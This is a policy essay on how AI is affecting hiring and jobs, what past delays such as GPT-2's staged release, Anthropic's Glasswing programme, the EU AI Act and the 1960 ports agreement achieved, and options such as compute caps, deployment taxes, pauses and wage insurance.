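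AI has probably reduced the hiring of young people in some occupations, but the 19% shortfall is best treated as an upper estimate of AI's effect. None of these studies shows AI causing large job losses among experienced workers.

### How fast the change has been

The gap for young workers has kept growing, but its growth has not sped up. By the same measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025, 32 months after ChatGPT's release, and 19% in June 2026. It therefore grew by about 5.6 percentage points a year until July 2025 and 4.4 a year after that. AI became much more capable during those last 11 months, so this is some evidence that hiring does not closely follow AI's abilities, though employers may not yet have reacted to the latest systems.

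If the adjustment continues at this speed, and mostly through hiring, it will resemble the slow version of the accounting example more than the fast one. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that students are also adjusting, increasingly choosing subjects that lead to jobs less exposed to AI. A student who changes course this year will graduate in a few years, which is soon enough if the change takes ten years but too late if it takes two.

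### If AI can do most jobs

In all the historical cases, there was other work for people to do, even if many never got it. Chinese imports disrupted the jobs of only a small part of the American workforce. The young women who did not become telephone operators could become typists because no machine could yet do a typist's job.

AI may affect both the job a person loses and the jobs they would normally move to. Clerical work, which absorbed many of those young women, is now among the most exposed to language models. In Denmark, the chatbot users who changed occupation often moved into IT support and clerical jobs, which were among the 11 highly exposed occupations in the survey. These moves raised their pay but may not protect them much if AI improves.

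If AI can do most jobs, workers will therefore probably move into new ones more slowly than they have in the past. But they could also move faster, since AI might make it easier to learn a new occupation or might create new kinds of work. No labour market has faced this situation, so the evidence cannot show how long the adjustment would take or whether most people would have work at the end of it.

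### Signs that displacement is outrunning re-employment

Layoff counts don't show whether displaced workers are finding new jobs fast enough. Suppose AI displaces 100,000 people a month, and each month a fifth of those looking for work find it. The number looking settles at 500,000, and the average search takes five months. Now suppose AI starts to displace 200,000 a month. If a fifth still find work each month, the number looking settles at a million, but the average search still takes five months. If employers can hire only 100,000 a month, the same number of layoffs makes the number looking grow by 100,000 every month. After a year, 1.7 million people are looking, and only 6% of them find work in the next month.

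The most useful measure is therefore how quickly people who lose exposed jobs find new ones, and whether they take longer as their number grows. Lichtenberg reports an early estimate by Goldman economist Pierfrancesco Mei, who found that people who have lost AI-exposed jobs since 2025 took about a month longer to find work than other displaced workers, and were about ten percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later. Those aged 35 or over took about five weeks longer to return to full-time work, and younger ones about three weeks longer. These effects were about as large as in earlier waves of technological change going back to 1979, so losing a job to AI seems, so far, about as bad as losing one to an earlier technology. The one-year figure is especially uncertain because it can include only people who lost their jobs at least a year before the estimate.

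Other measures could give an earlier warning. Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, found that job-finding and job-switching rates have fallen more for workers highly exposed to AI than for others since language models arrived. A growing queue would produce this pattern, but so would employers hiring fewer office workers for other reasons. If exposed workers were also losing jobs at a higher rate than before, the first explanation would be more likely. In the ADP data, the rate at which workers leave or lose jobs has fallen since 2022 at every level of exposure.

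Pay after re-employment is another sign, because a worker who cannot find a good job may take one that pays less. Among Americans who lost long-held full-time jobs between 2023 and 2025 and found full-time work again, about 49% earned at least as much as before, down from about 62% in the previous survey. These figures cover all displaced workers, few of whom lost their jobs because of AI. Falling pay in the occupations that displaced workers move into would be more specific evidence of crowding. If accountants were retraining as electricians faster than demand for electricians grew, electricians' wages should start to fall behind other workers' wages.

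The economy is now weak enough to affect most of these figures. US payrolls fell by 6,000 in November 2026, when forecasters had expected a rise of 90,000. A recession would slow everyone's search for work, so comparing displaced workers from more and less exposed jobs would matter more than the level of unemployment. That comparison would be less reliable if AI also pushed more people to compete for the less exposed jobs, because both groups would then take longer to find work.

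Most of the necessary data also arrive late. The government's survey of displaced workers covers three years at a time and comes out every two years. If it keeps to that schedule, people who lost their jobs in February 2026 will not appear in the results until the summer of 2028. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* is much faster. In it, Richardson reports that employment in highly exposed occupations grew by 0.1% in the year to July, compared with 1.1% in the least exposed. But these figures count people who have jobs. To find out whether workers were being displaced faster than they were being re-employed, a government would need to follow displaced workers month by month.

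## What has been done with time gained by delay

Anyone who wants to slow AI has to answer Amodei's question of what they would do with the extra time. He thinks alignment researchers could now make good use of an extra year or two. Parliaments and labour ministries need their own answer, and past delays give some idea of whether they would find one.

A delay helps society adapt only if it gains time before most people face the technology, somebody uses that time to prepare, and the preparation is possible without widespread use. Bernardi and colleagues distinguish reactive adaptation, which responds to harm as it appears, from proactive adaptation, which anticipates it. While a delay keeps a technology away from everyone, only proactive adaptation can happen.

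Few cases are well documented, and they are not a fair sample, because people write about delays that ended in success or scandal, while delays that nobody used to prepare usually leave no record. None of the five cases below involved delaying AI to protect jobs, and one is not about AI.

### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write a fairly convincing page of text. OpenAI published only a version about a twelfth the size of the full model, because it feared that people would use the full model to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

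The staged release took nine months, but it gained less time than that because two recent Brown University graduates published a copy of the full model in August. They had trained it with about $50,000 worth of computing.

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) describes how OpenAI and several universities used the time. They tested how credible readers found the model's text and whether extremists could adapt the model for propaganda. They also built a detector that recognised the full model's writing about 95% of the time, and they found no strong evidence of misuse.

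This work required access to the model, though not public access, and it soon became outdated. In 2023 OpenAI released a new detector for text from more recent models. It caught only 26% of AI-written passages in the company's own tests, and OpenAI withdrew it within six months. There is little sign that schools used the delay in 2019 to prepare for pupils who could generate essays, and they would not have learned much about ChatGPT from a model as weak as GPT-2.

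OpenAI now cites its delay in releasing GPT-2 as an example of "outsized caution" caused by its old belief that AGI would arrive suddenly, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, disagrees. He argues that releasing GPT-2 in steps was already a form of iterative deployment, and that many safety experts welcomed it given what anyone knew at the time. Both views are compatible with the evidence. The delay probably prevented little harm, but it also had few drawbacks, and OpenAI could not have known in February what researchers would find over the next nine months.

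### A head start for software defenders

Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 is a better test, because the danger was more specific and the defenders knew what to do about it. The model was exceptionally good at finding security flaws in software and working out how to exploit them. The case is relevant because people can still misuse a well-aligned model.

On 7 April, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) provided an AI model to 11 large partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic used the next nine weeks to build safeguards that pass requests about hacking to a weaker model, then released a version for general use, Claude Fable 5. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a general way around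 the safeguards without finding one, although the UK's AI Security Institute made some progress in a short test.

The safeguards extend the defenders' head start beyond the public release, until attackers can get a comparable model without such safeguards, most likely one that anyone can download. The institute (AISI) found that the best downloadable model it tested was four to seven months behind the leading closed models at hacking. Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend. If downloadable models also had to make up those seven months, the head start could last up to 14 months.

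Organisations that could fix their own code used the time well. In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update reported that Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as with an earlier model. The security company Palo Alto Networks put out a release with more than five times its usual number of patches.

Open-source software, which often depends on volunteers, did much worse. By 22 May, its maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

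The backlog then grew. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) describes a review by the security company VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. The review, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026), found only 15 new fixes since September. Anthropic's own dashboard (2026) gives a higher total, and *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) recorded the dashboard's earlier figure.

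| | Early September 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Marked as fixed in the ledger | 202 | 217 |
| Patched, according to the dashboard | 421 | 629 |

*Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that the dashboard counts every reported flaw for which maintainers have since released a fix, even if they never answered the report. This makes it the better of the two counts of fixes for measuring progress. It rose by 208 in about eight weeks, or about 26 a week. At that rate, maintainers would need more than three years to patch the other 4,458 flaws reported to them.

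The true backlog is probably smaller. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports directly to maintainers, and warns that these may include false alarms. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, examined 34 reports and concluded that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities. Cornelißen also points out that the public figures leave out flaws that partners such as Microsoft fixed in their own products, and that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data. But false alarms still take up volunteers' time. Aspen Digital also reviewed the months since April and concluded that faster discovery had not led to faster repair.

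Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. The credits, which made up most of this support, helped people find more flaws. Finding flaws was already fast, but there were too few people to check and repair them.

This delay gained time, and some organisations used it well. The defenders needed the model to find these flaws so quickly, but they did not need everyone else to have it. Preparation therefore does not always require a choice between secrecy and general release.

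### The European timetable

The EU AI Act is a test of whether institutions prepare when they have years of warning. It became law in 2024, with rules due to take effect in stages until 2027. The delay applied to the law, not the technology, so companies could keep selling AI that screened job applicants or assessed benefit claims while they waited for the rules on such high-risk systems.

Some of the EU's AI Act took effect on schedule, with the bans on certain uses of AI starting in February 2025, the rules for general-purpose models in August 2025, and most of the remaining rules in August 2026. But the technical standards for high-risk systems, which would give companies a recognised way to comply, were not ready. In May 2023, the European Commission asked two standards bodies to write them by April 2025, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October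 2026). The bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the others are still in development.

The EU postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the standards were missing and partly because some countries had difficulty setting up their national authorities. It moved the rules for stand-alone systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028.

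The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the EU mostly gave itself more time, because the law's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and the changes that came with the postponement were largely cosmetic. If Raposo is right, companies will face the same problem in December 2027 that they would have faced in August 2026. But the standards bodies may have missed their deadlines because agreeing on technical standards across a continent takes more than two years, not because they were idle. In that case, the original timetable was unrealistic and the extra time was necessary.

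The Act also shows the risk of preparing too early. The Commission's original proposal in 2021 had no chapter on general-purpose models. Member states and the European Parliament added one during negotiations, which were still under way when ChatGPT came out. If the EU had finished the law a year before ChatGPT, it would have been ready in time but would have contained little about the most widely used AI systems.

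### The Pacific ports agreement

The clearest example of people preparing for job losses comes from the US West Coast ports. For decades, union rules had slowed mechanisation by limiting the weight of each load and requiring minimum numbers of workers. In the late 1950s, the leaders of the longshoremen's union concluded that they could not resist machines indefinitely and asked what the employers would pay for the right to introduce them.

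The result was the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement of 1960. The union gave up many of its restrictive rules, and the employers agreed to pay $29 million, including $1.5 million from an interim agreement the year before. In return:

- Employers could not lay off fully registered longshoremen because of the new methods.
- If mechanisation reduced the available work, the fund would top up their weekly earnings to a guaranteed minimum.
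- A longshoreman with 25 years' service received $7,920 on retiring at 65, or could retire at 62 and receive the same sum as $220 a month for three years.

The retirement payments applied the retirement arithmetic from the accounting example. They encouraged older workers to leave a shrinking occupation, which reduced the need to dismiss younger ones. The economist Paul Hartman found in *Collective Bargaining and Productivity* (1969) that productivity rose strongly under the agreement and that the employers saved far more than they had paid.

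The agreement passes the second test easily and does fairly well on the third. Union leaders had already seen machines handle sugar and other bulk cargo, and one company had been shipping containers to Hawaii since 1958. This limited experience was enough for them to negotiate the guarantees before containers had taken over most of the work.

How much the delay itself contributed is harder to judge. The old rules gained time, but the employers paid because the union had the power to keep those rules in force. Most accountants and clerks have no such power. The union was also lucky, because cargo traffic grew so much, partly due to the Vietnam War, that the fund never had to top up anyone's earnings. The agreement did not cover casual workers or those with less secure registration. It also did not settle matters permanently, and in 1971 the union began a strike that lasted more than four months,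 partly over who would pack and unpack containers.

### Driverless cars

Delay can do harm when a technology is safer than what it replaces, as with driverless cars. Google began testing them on public roads in 2009, but its sister company Waymo could not charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours until California allowed it in August 2023. Regulators caused only part of that delay, because for most of those years the cars were not good enough to drive without a person at the wheel.

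Waymo's researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities, in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (2025). They found that the driverless cars had 85% fewer crashes involving serious injury. The distance was too short to measure the effect on deaths, because Americans have only about 1.26 road deaths per 100 million miles driven.

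Suppose, however, that driverless cars prevent 80% of deaths. Delaying a fleet that would drive 100 million miles a year then leads to about one extra death for each year of delay. If the fleet would drive 320 billion miles a year, about a tenth of all American driving, each year of delay leads to about 3,200 extra deaths. Delay therefore leads to few extra deaths while a fleet is small, unless it also postpones the fleet's growth.

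In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation compared allowing driverless cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were nearly perfect. Under many assumptions about how the technology would improve and spread, waiting would lead to hundreds of thousands more deaths over several decades. One reason is that driverless cars improve through driving, so delaying their use also delays their improvement.

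Governments used some of the time. California built a permit system for self-driving cars that required companies to test first with a driver, then without one, and to report collisions. In October 2023, a car belonging to the company Cruise hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. The state suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days later. Regulators could act quickly because the permit system already existed, but the fault was discovered only once the car was operating on public streets.

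Britain did more of the work in advance. Its law commissions, the official bodies that recommend legal reforms, began studying driverless cars in 2018 and reported in 2022. Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act in 2024, before the country had any commercial driverless taxis. One provision protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for how the car drives itself. Legislators could write that protection without waiting for accidents, because it was clear from the start that existing law assumed a human driver.

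### Whether people start before they have to

The best argument that delay only postpones the problem is that people act in response to deadlines and visible harm. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei gives an example from Anthropic's lobbying. In 2023 and 2024, the company expected AI to become dangerous but could not say exactly how. It feared that early rules would create pointless paperwork and miss the real risks, so it asked mainly for transparency. After Mythos Preview showed what AI could do to computer security, Anthropic proposed mandatory testing, and Amodei found policymakers more willing to act. If nobody had built such a model for another two years, legislators might well have been no more willing to act during those years than before.

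The best opposing argument is that some preparations take a minimum amount of time, however urgent they are. The British law took six years from the start of the review to the final vote. A maintainer can write a patch faster under pressure, but still has to test that it does not break the programs that rely on the software. Someone who needs a two-year course to change occupation can't finish it in two months, even if their old job disappears sooner than expected.

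Each argument is right about some tasks, depending on when the work starts. Suppose a government needs 24 months to train people to check an AI system's decisions on disability benefits, and the system is due to launch in 12 months. If training starts today, a one-year delay would let it finish by launch. If the government waits until six months before launch to start, whenever launch is, training will finish 18 months late with or without the delay.

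A deadline can make people start earlier, but it does little to speed up those who are already working as fast as they can. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to introduce a 30-day disclosure period for serious software flaws in January 2027, instead of the usual 90 days. The shorter period may push a company with idle engineers to fix its products sooner, but a volunteer with 40 unread reports would gain more from the help of a second volunteer. Attackers will benefit if the flaw is still unfixed when the details are published.

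### What separated used time from wasted time

The ports agreement made the union and the employers responsible for a specific task, protecting the earnings of a known group of workers. They had enough money to do it, $29 million, and the agreement ran until the middle of 1966. A commitment to "help workers adjust to mechanisation" would have been much weaker, because nobody could have said whether the parties had kept it.

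Each of the other cases lacked at least one of these. With GPT-2, researchers were responsible for studying misuse and did so, but nobody was responsible for preparing schools. In open-source software, the task was clear, but it fell to volunteers who had not agreed to do it and were mostly unpaid. Mozilla's own engineers took on the same kind of task and finished much of it within weeks.

Two bodies had the task of preparing the European standards by a deadline, but the companies waiting for the standards had no reason to hurry them, since every delay postponed the companies' obligations. In the ports, employers could have the machines they wanted only after agreeing to pay for the guarantees, so they had a reason to get the preparation done.

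If the work is not finished by the end date, a government must either let the technology in while people are unprepared or extend the delay, which makes the next deadline less believable. It can avoid some of this by setting dates for intermediate steps, such as hiring the first trainers by March and training the first thousand people by September. If it has hired no trainers by March, it knows early that the problem is not a lack of time.

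## Ways to slow deployment, and ways to help people without slowing it

A government that has decided how to use extra time still has to choose what to slow. It could tax firms that use the accounting system, require permission in each sector, or let a few firms use it first. It could also limit how fast developers build stronger systems, or stop them from building any. These policies slow different things and protect different people.

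| Instrument | What it slows | Whom it helps most | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary automation tax | Adoption | Workers whose jobs AI can already do | AI gets cheaper faster than the tax rises |
| Permission sector by sector | Adoption in the chosen sectors | People who rely on services that are hard to restore, such as disability benefits | Professions use it to keep out competitors |
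| Staged release | Deployment | People who can prepare with early access, such as software defenders | Nobody outside the first group prepares |
| Limits on capability growth | Development | Courts, schools and others who need time between generations of AI | Companies disguise their research, and existing systems keep spreading |
| Full pause | Development, and deployment if it covers new releases | People threatened by systems that do not exist yet | Other countries continue, or the pause never ends |

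Permission by sector would probably need new laws. Amodei wants the US government to be able to block a model's release, but only over the risk of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, or automated research that could worsen these dangers. A regulator with only that power could not block the accounting system to protect accountants.

### Layered limits and a deployment tax

The most detailed design for a slowdown comes from the blogger felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* It is based on a "critical window", a range of AI capability in which preparation achieves the most. For unemployment, the window might open when AI has just begun to displace workers, because voters then have a reason to demand help. A good slowdown lengthens the time society spends in the window. A six-month halt long before the window would only postpone it, and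 might shorten it if AI progress then caught up quickly.

The proposal has four parts:

1. A hard cap on the computing that each company can use for research and development in a year.
2. A progressive tax on research computing below the cap, starting high enough to spare small companies.
3. A cap on the computing in any single training run.
4. A tax on the use of AI that rises with the system's capability.

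To see how the tax and the cap work together, suppose a unit of computing costs $1 billion, the tax starts after 40 units a year, and the cap is 100 units. The tax rate is 10% on the next 20 units, 50% on the 20 after that, and 200% on the rest. A company that uses 90 units pays $90 billion for the computing and $32 billion in tax, and one more unit would cost it $3 billion, including tax. It can still buy that unit if the research is valuable enough, but it cannot go past 100 units, however much it is willing to pay.

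The third part, a separate cap on final training runs, stops a company from putting its whole computing allowance into a single run. Final runs use only about a tenth of a company's research computing, according to an estimate for one developer, so without the cap, that run could be about ten times the usual size.

The two caps are mainly for misalignment and catastrophic misuse, where harm might appear suddenly once AI passes some threshold, so they are less necessary if AI is well aligned. felipecalerof intends the progressive tax for social harms that grow gradually with the speed of progress, and the deployment tax for job loss, so these taxes matter most for adaptation.

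The deployment tax is based on the assumption that stronger systems are more likely to replace workers and weaker ones are more likely to assist them. If the evidence showed that job loss depended instead on how much AI was used, a flat tax would be better. If AI were not replacing workers at all, there would be no tax.

Downloadable models limit how high the tax can go. If a firm pays an accountant $50,000 a year and could use an AI system for $15,000 instead, the tax would have to exceed 233% to make the accountant cheaper. But if the firm could run a downloadable model on its own machines for $20,000, it would switch to that model once the tax passed 33%, and the accountant would lose the job anyway. Capability is also hard to measure, since the amount of computing used for each answer is only a rough guide to it.

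The limits would take effect when certain triggers showed that they were necessary:

- For catastrophic risks, tests of a model's alignment and dangerous abilities.
- For job loss, unemployment and earlier signs of displacement specific to AI.
- For AI that speeds up its own development, the productivity of AI researchers, the share of computing that companies spend on using AI for research, and the rate of improvement on tests.

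felipecalerof suggests automatic triggers, or a schedule of limits that applies unless someone overrides it, because a central body might react too slowly. A trigger based on national unemployment could go off in an ordinary recession, when a new tax on firms would be unwelcome. But if companies saved their automation layoffs for downturns, as they have before, the tax might also be most useful in a recession.

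### A slowdown or a pause

felipecalerof is unsure whether a slowdown will ever be desirable, but generally prefers one to a pause because regulators can adjust it as they learn. An argument from September 2026 goes further and proposes a slowdown that nobody has to time. It would stretch the amount of progress AI made in 2025 over five to ten years, starting as soon as possible. Workers would have longer to retrain, legislators would have longer to guarantee people an income, and students could better predict which jobs would exist when they graduated.

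Critics of this argument reply that choosing the right speed is as hard as choosing when to start and end a pause. A government that cannot tell when to end a pause may also be unable to tell whether slow progress is safe. They add that a pause is simpler to enforce, and that progress could resume slowly afterwards. One critic would advance in steps, pausing after each until people broadly agree that they understand the current systems and know how to respond to their effects.

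A slowdown has a clear advantage for adaptation, because people keep getting experience with somewhat stronger systems. But the speed proposed in September is extremely slow. If AI that could cure a common cancer were three years away at the 2025 pace, it would be 15 to 30 years away at the proposed speed. At half the 2025 pace, it would be only six years away.

Progress in steps may work better than steady progress when the preparation comes in large pieces. A court system has to appoint whole judges, so it cannot match its staff to each small improvement in legal chatbots, but it could settle on the staff it needs for one generation before the next arrives. felipecalerof accepts that a pause could be right if preparation takes so long that nothing else provides enough time, if harm would appear suddenly, if there would be no warning signs, or if preparation would be no more effective later.

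### The gap between internal and public AI

Slowing deployment without slowing development can protect accountants and give courts time, but then only a few companies and governments have the strongest systems. Good alignment does not solve this problem, because the systems do what those companies and governments want. The developer of the accounting system could use it to enter the accounting business, and could use other unreleased systems to trade shares or lobby legislators. Everyone else would have trouble preparing for abilities they had never seen.

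The gap also widens as development speeds up. If AI improves by 10 points a year on some scale and the public gets each system a year late, the developer is 10 points ahead. If automating AI research then raises progress to 30 points a year, the same delay puts the developer 30 points ahead.

Bostrom recommends building advanced AI quickly and then being ready to pause briefly before full deployment ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"), because safety researchers can learn the most from a finished system. If AI were already well aligned, they would have much less to learn, and the pause would come when the gap between the developer and the public could be at its widest.

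Slowing development reduces the danger of a future seizure of power if it applies to all the leading companies and to government projects. It also gives voters and legislators more time between generations of AI. But it delays cures and the other benefits of new AI, and does little for people whose jobs existing systems can do. A government worried about accountants losing their jobs this year should slow adoption, while one worried about a seizure of power has more reason to slow development or open it to inspection.

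AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* offers two ways to slow development without keeping AI from the public. In the first, each company would have to use at least, say, 70% of its computing power to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research that it publishes, leaving at most 5% to make AI more capable. In the second, companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. The public would then probably get each model before companies used it to help build the next one, which AI Futures Project calls a "negative internal-public gap".

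These proposals are meant to reduce the risk of human extinction, and the first could make job losses worse for a while. If a company now uses 40% of its computing to serve customers, a 70% minimum would increase the computing available to them by three-quarters. Prices would probably fall, and firms would adopt AI sooner. A government that wanted to slow both development and job loss would also need a deployment tax or something similar.

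Disclosure is a milder response to the gap. The Institute for Progress wants companies to publish information about how far they have automated their own AI research, and Congress to require incident reports. Legislators would then know how far behind they were, though the public would still not have the stronger systems.

### Enforcement, rivals and incumbents

To tax firms for replacing workers with AI, a government must be able to tell when they have done so. If the tax applies only when a firm dismisses accountants, a firm that stops hiring them pays nothing, and neither does a new firm that has used AI from its first day. If the tax applies to all AI use, it also falls on an accountant who uses AI to take on more clients.

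A tax on computing would be easier to collect. The economist Simon Johnson, quoted in Albrecht's *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, calls it a "sensible policy lever to slow down automation". Albrecht agrees that it would slow automation, but opposes it. The tax would also fall on drug design and weather forecasting, which is a good reason to prefer a narrower one, even if it is harder to run.

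Some work can also move abroad. A client could send its records to a foreign firm and receive finished accounts, and the tax office would have no way to tell whether a person or an AI system had prepared them. Hospitals, courts and benefits offices cannot move abroad as easily, so permission by sector is more practical there than in bookkeeping.

Rival countries are a bigger obstacle to slowing development than to slowing adoption. A country that phases in AI accountants gives up some savings for a few years, while one that stops building stronger models may fear losing a war. AI Futures Project argues that limits on American companies would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy and less advanced methods to steal. That would only reduce the problem, since China also does its own research. felipecalerof thinks a slowdown might become possible through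 an international agreement, or if the US gained a large enough lead to slow down alone.

The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably restrain AI development a good deal, but is pessimistic about how feasible this is, especially between countries. Well-aligned AI would make agreement harder in one respect, because a government would have less reason to fear its own systems and might worry only about being second.

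Existing professions and companies may use a slowdown to protect themselves. About 24% of American workers have a licence or professional certificate, and Anthropic's Economic Policy Framework (2026) cites evidence that licensing reduces employment and raises prices without a corresponding benefit. If an accountants' association decided when AI could sign accounts, it would have a strong reason to keep refusing. A safer rule would require an independent regulator to publish its test in advance and grant permission on a fixed date unless it could show that the system was likely to cause serious harm.

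### How a pause can backfire

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could make things worse. These would still matter if AI were well aligned:

- The pause comes too early and looks pointless, so people are less willing to accept another when they need it.
- The rules add paperwork and slow down useful products without reducing the real dangers.
- An exemption for national security moves AI work into the military, where there is less public oversight and a coup may be easier to prepare.
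- The pause causes a recession, and people start to see politics as a fight over a fixed amount of wealth.
- Governments create a powerful system of control to enforce the pause, and the world becomes more totalitarian.
- AI advances explosively when the pause ends, because chips and methods kept improving.
- A short moratorium, intended to let society adjust, becomes a permanent ban.

The last danger applies to slowing AI for the sake of adaptation. Bostrom suggests that the people in charge might always be young and healthy enough to prefer waiting. Each time the end date arrived, a new group with the same interest would postpone it again. Adaptation also has no obvious end point. A safety pause could end when a model passed an agreed test, but some workers will always need retraining and some laws will always be out of date.

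How long a pause can last depends on who pauses. If only the leading developer pauses, the pause ends when its rivals catch up, and Bostrom estimates that leads are only a few months long. That is too short for most social change. A strictly enforced international ban would leave nowhere for development to continue, so it could last much longer but is also more likely to become permanent.

A tax on AI use that falls every year by law avoids some of these problems. Firms could still use AI where it was most valuable. Accountants who had kept their jobs would probably campaign to extend the tax, but they would have to do so openly because an extension would require a new vote.

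### Supporting people directly

A government could instead let AI spread as fast as firms want to use it, and help the people who lose their jobs. Anthropic and OpenAI published proposals for such help in 2026. Anthropic ties its proposals to the US unemployment rate, which was 4.3% when it published them in June.

| US unemployment | Anthropic's main suggestions |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts for all adults, wage insurance, training grants, easier licensing, and tax credits for firms that move staff into new roles |
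| About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits, help for particular industries, payments to people whose benefits have run out, and rules that manage the pace of displacement |
| Above any historical peak | Long-term income support and new taxes, possibly with a basic income or a sovereign wealth fund |

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) describes its ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory". They include a public wealth fund, partly financed by AI companies, that would pay returns directly to citizens. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026), the company also suggests taxes on automated labour, trials of a 32-hour week, and benefits that rise automatically when displacement passes a threshold and fall again when conditions improve. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* adds benefits that workers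 can keep when they change jobs.

Both companies have an interest in this approach, because support paid for largely by taxpayers lets them keep selling AI to employers. Fortune (2026) reported in June that both were also preparing to sell shares to the public. Lucia Velasco, a former head of AI policy at a United Nations office, told the journalist Sharon Goldman (2026, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*) that OpenAI was "the most interested party" in the discussion, but thought the paper deserved to be taken seriously. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment called the paper cover for "regulatory nihilism", arguing that such large reforms will not happen unless someone does the political work. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age is a Policymercial* points out that the paper asks for subsidies to build energy infrastructure for AI but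 is vague about how the wealth fund would work.

Some of the proposals would cost the companies money, including the taxes on AI profits that OpenAI proposes. Anthropic also accepts that the government might have to slow the rollout, but only at around 10% unemployment. The US labour force is about 170 million, so nearly ten million more people would be out of work by then than in June. Anthropic wants any such rules to apply to every firm, because a firm that slowed down alone would lose business to competitors. That argument is sound, and rules that applied to every firm would also protect Anthropic.

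Policies that support workers can also slow AI deployment or reduce the need to slow it. A tax credit paid to employers for keeping staff makes them replace people more slowly. Easier licensing reduces the need for delay by letting displaced workers move to new jobs faster. In the example of 100,000 displaced workers, if other sectors could hire 20,000 a year instead of 10,000, the average wait would fall from five years to two and a half, and a government would need only half as long to phase in the technology.

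### Evidence on wage insurance and retraining

Wage insurance pays part of the difference when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job. An American programme for workers displaced by trade paid half the difference, up to $10,000, for up to two years to those aged 50 or over. Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared people just above and below the age limit in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024). Eligible workers were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the first two years, and earned about a quarter more over four years. The programme paid for itself through lower unemployment benefits and higher tax revenue.

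A randomised trial in Canada was less successful. It offered displaced workers 75% of their lost earnings for up to two years if they found a full-time job within six months. The offer raised the share who did so by only about four percentage points and hardly reduced spending on unemployment benefits.

Even the American programme replaced only a small part of what people lost. The men in Davis and von Wachter's study lost the equivalent of 1.4 years' earnings when they were laid off in good times. For someone who had earned $60,000 a year, that is $84,000, about eight times the insurance's maximum payout. A government could raise the limit, but wage insurance would still not help people who cannot find a job.

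Results for retraining vary widely. In a large American trial of the Job Training Partnership Act during the late 1980s, the offer of training and related help raised earnings over 30 months by about 10% for women and 5% for men. Programmes that train people for particular employers and industries have done better. Lawrence Katz and colleagues, in *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (2022), report earnings gains of 12% to 34%. But these programmes chose their trainees carefully and mostly served low-wage workers, so they might help a displaced accountant less.

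Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan found in *Estimating the Returns to Community College Schooling for Displaced Workers* (2005) that, among people who had lost long-held jobs, a year of college raised later earnings by about 9% for men and 13% for women. For a man whose pay has fallen from $60,000 to $45,000, a 9% rise recovers about $4,000 of the $15,000 he lost. If he gives up a year's pay to study, he needs about 11 years to earn it back, which is reasonable at 35 but not at 60. He will earn it back only if AI does not take over his new occupation in the meantime.

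### What money can replace

Regular payments can replace lost income if they are large enough. Unemployment benefits usually have an upper limit, so they tend to replace a smaller share of an accountant's pay than of a cashier's. A benefit capped at $500 a week replaces at most 29% of a $90,000 salary. Brookings includes more generous benefits for white-collar workers among the ideas under discussion in the United States.

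A public wealth fund would have to be enormous to do the same job. A $1 trillion fund that paid out 4% annually would give each American about $120 a year. Investment accounts grow slowly. At 5% a year, $5,000 becomes about $5,800 in three years and $13,300 in 20. Anthropic acknowledges that the accounts it proposes would not make up for permanent job losses that happen soon, so it suggests starting them early.

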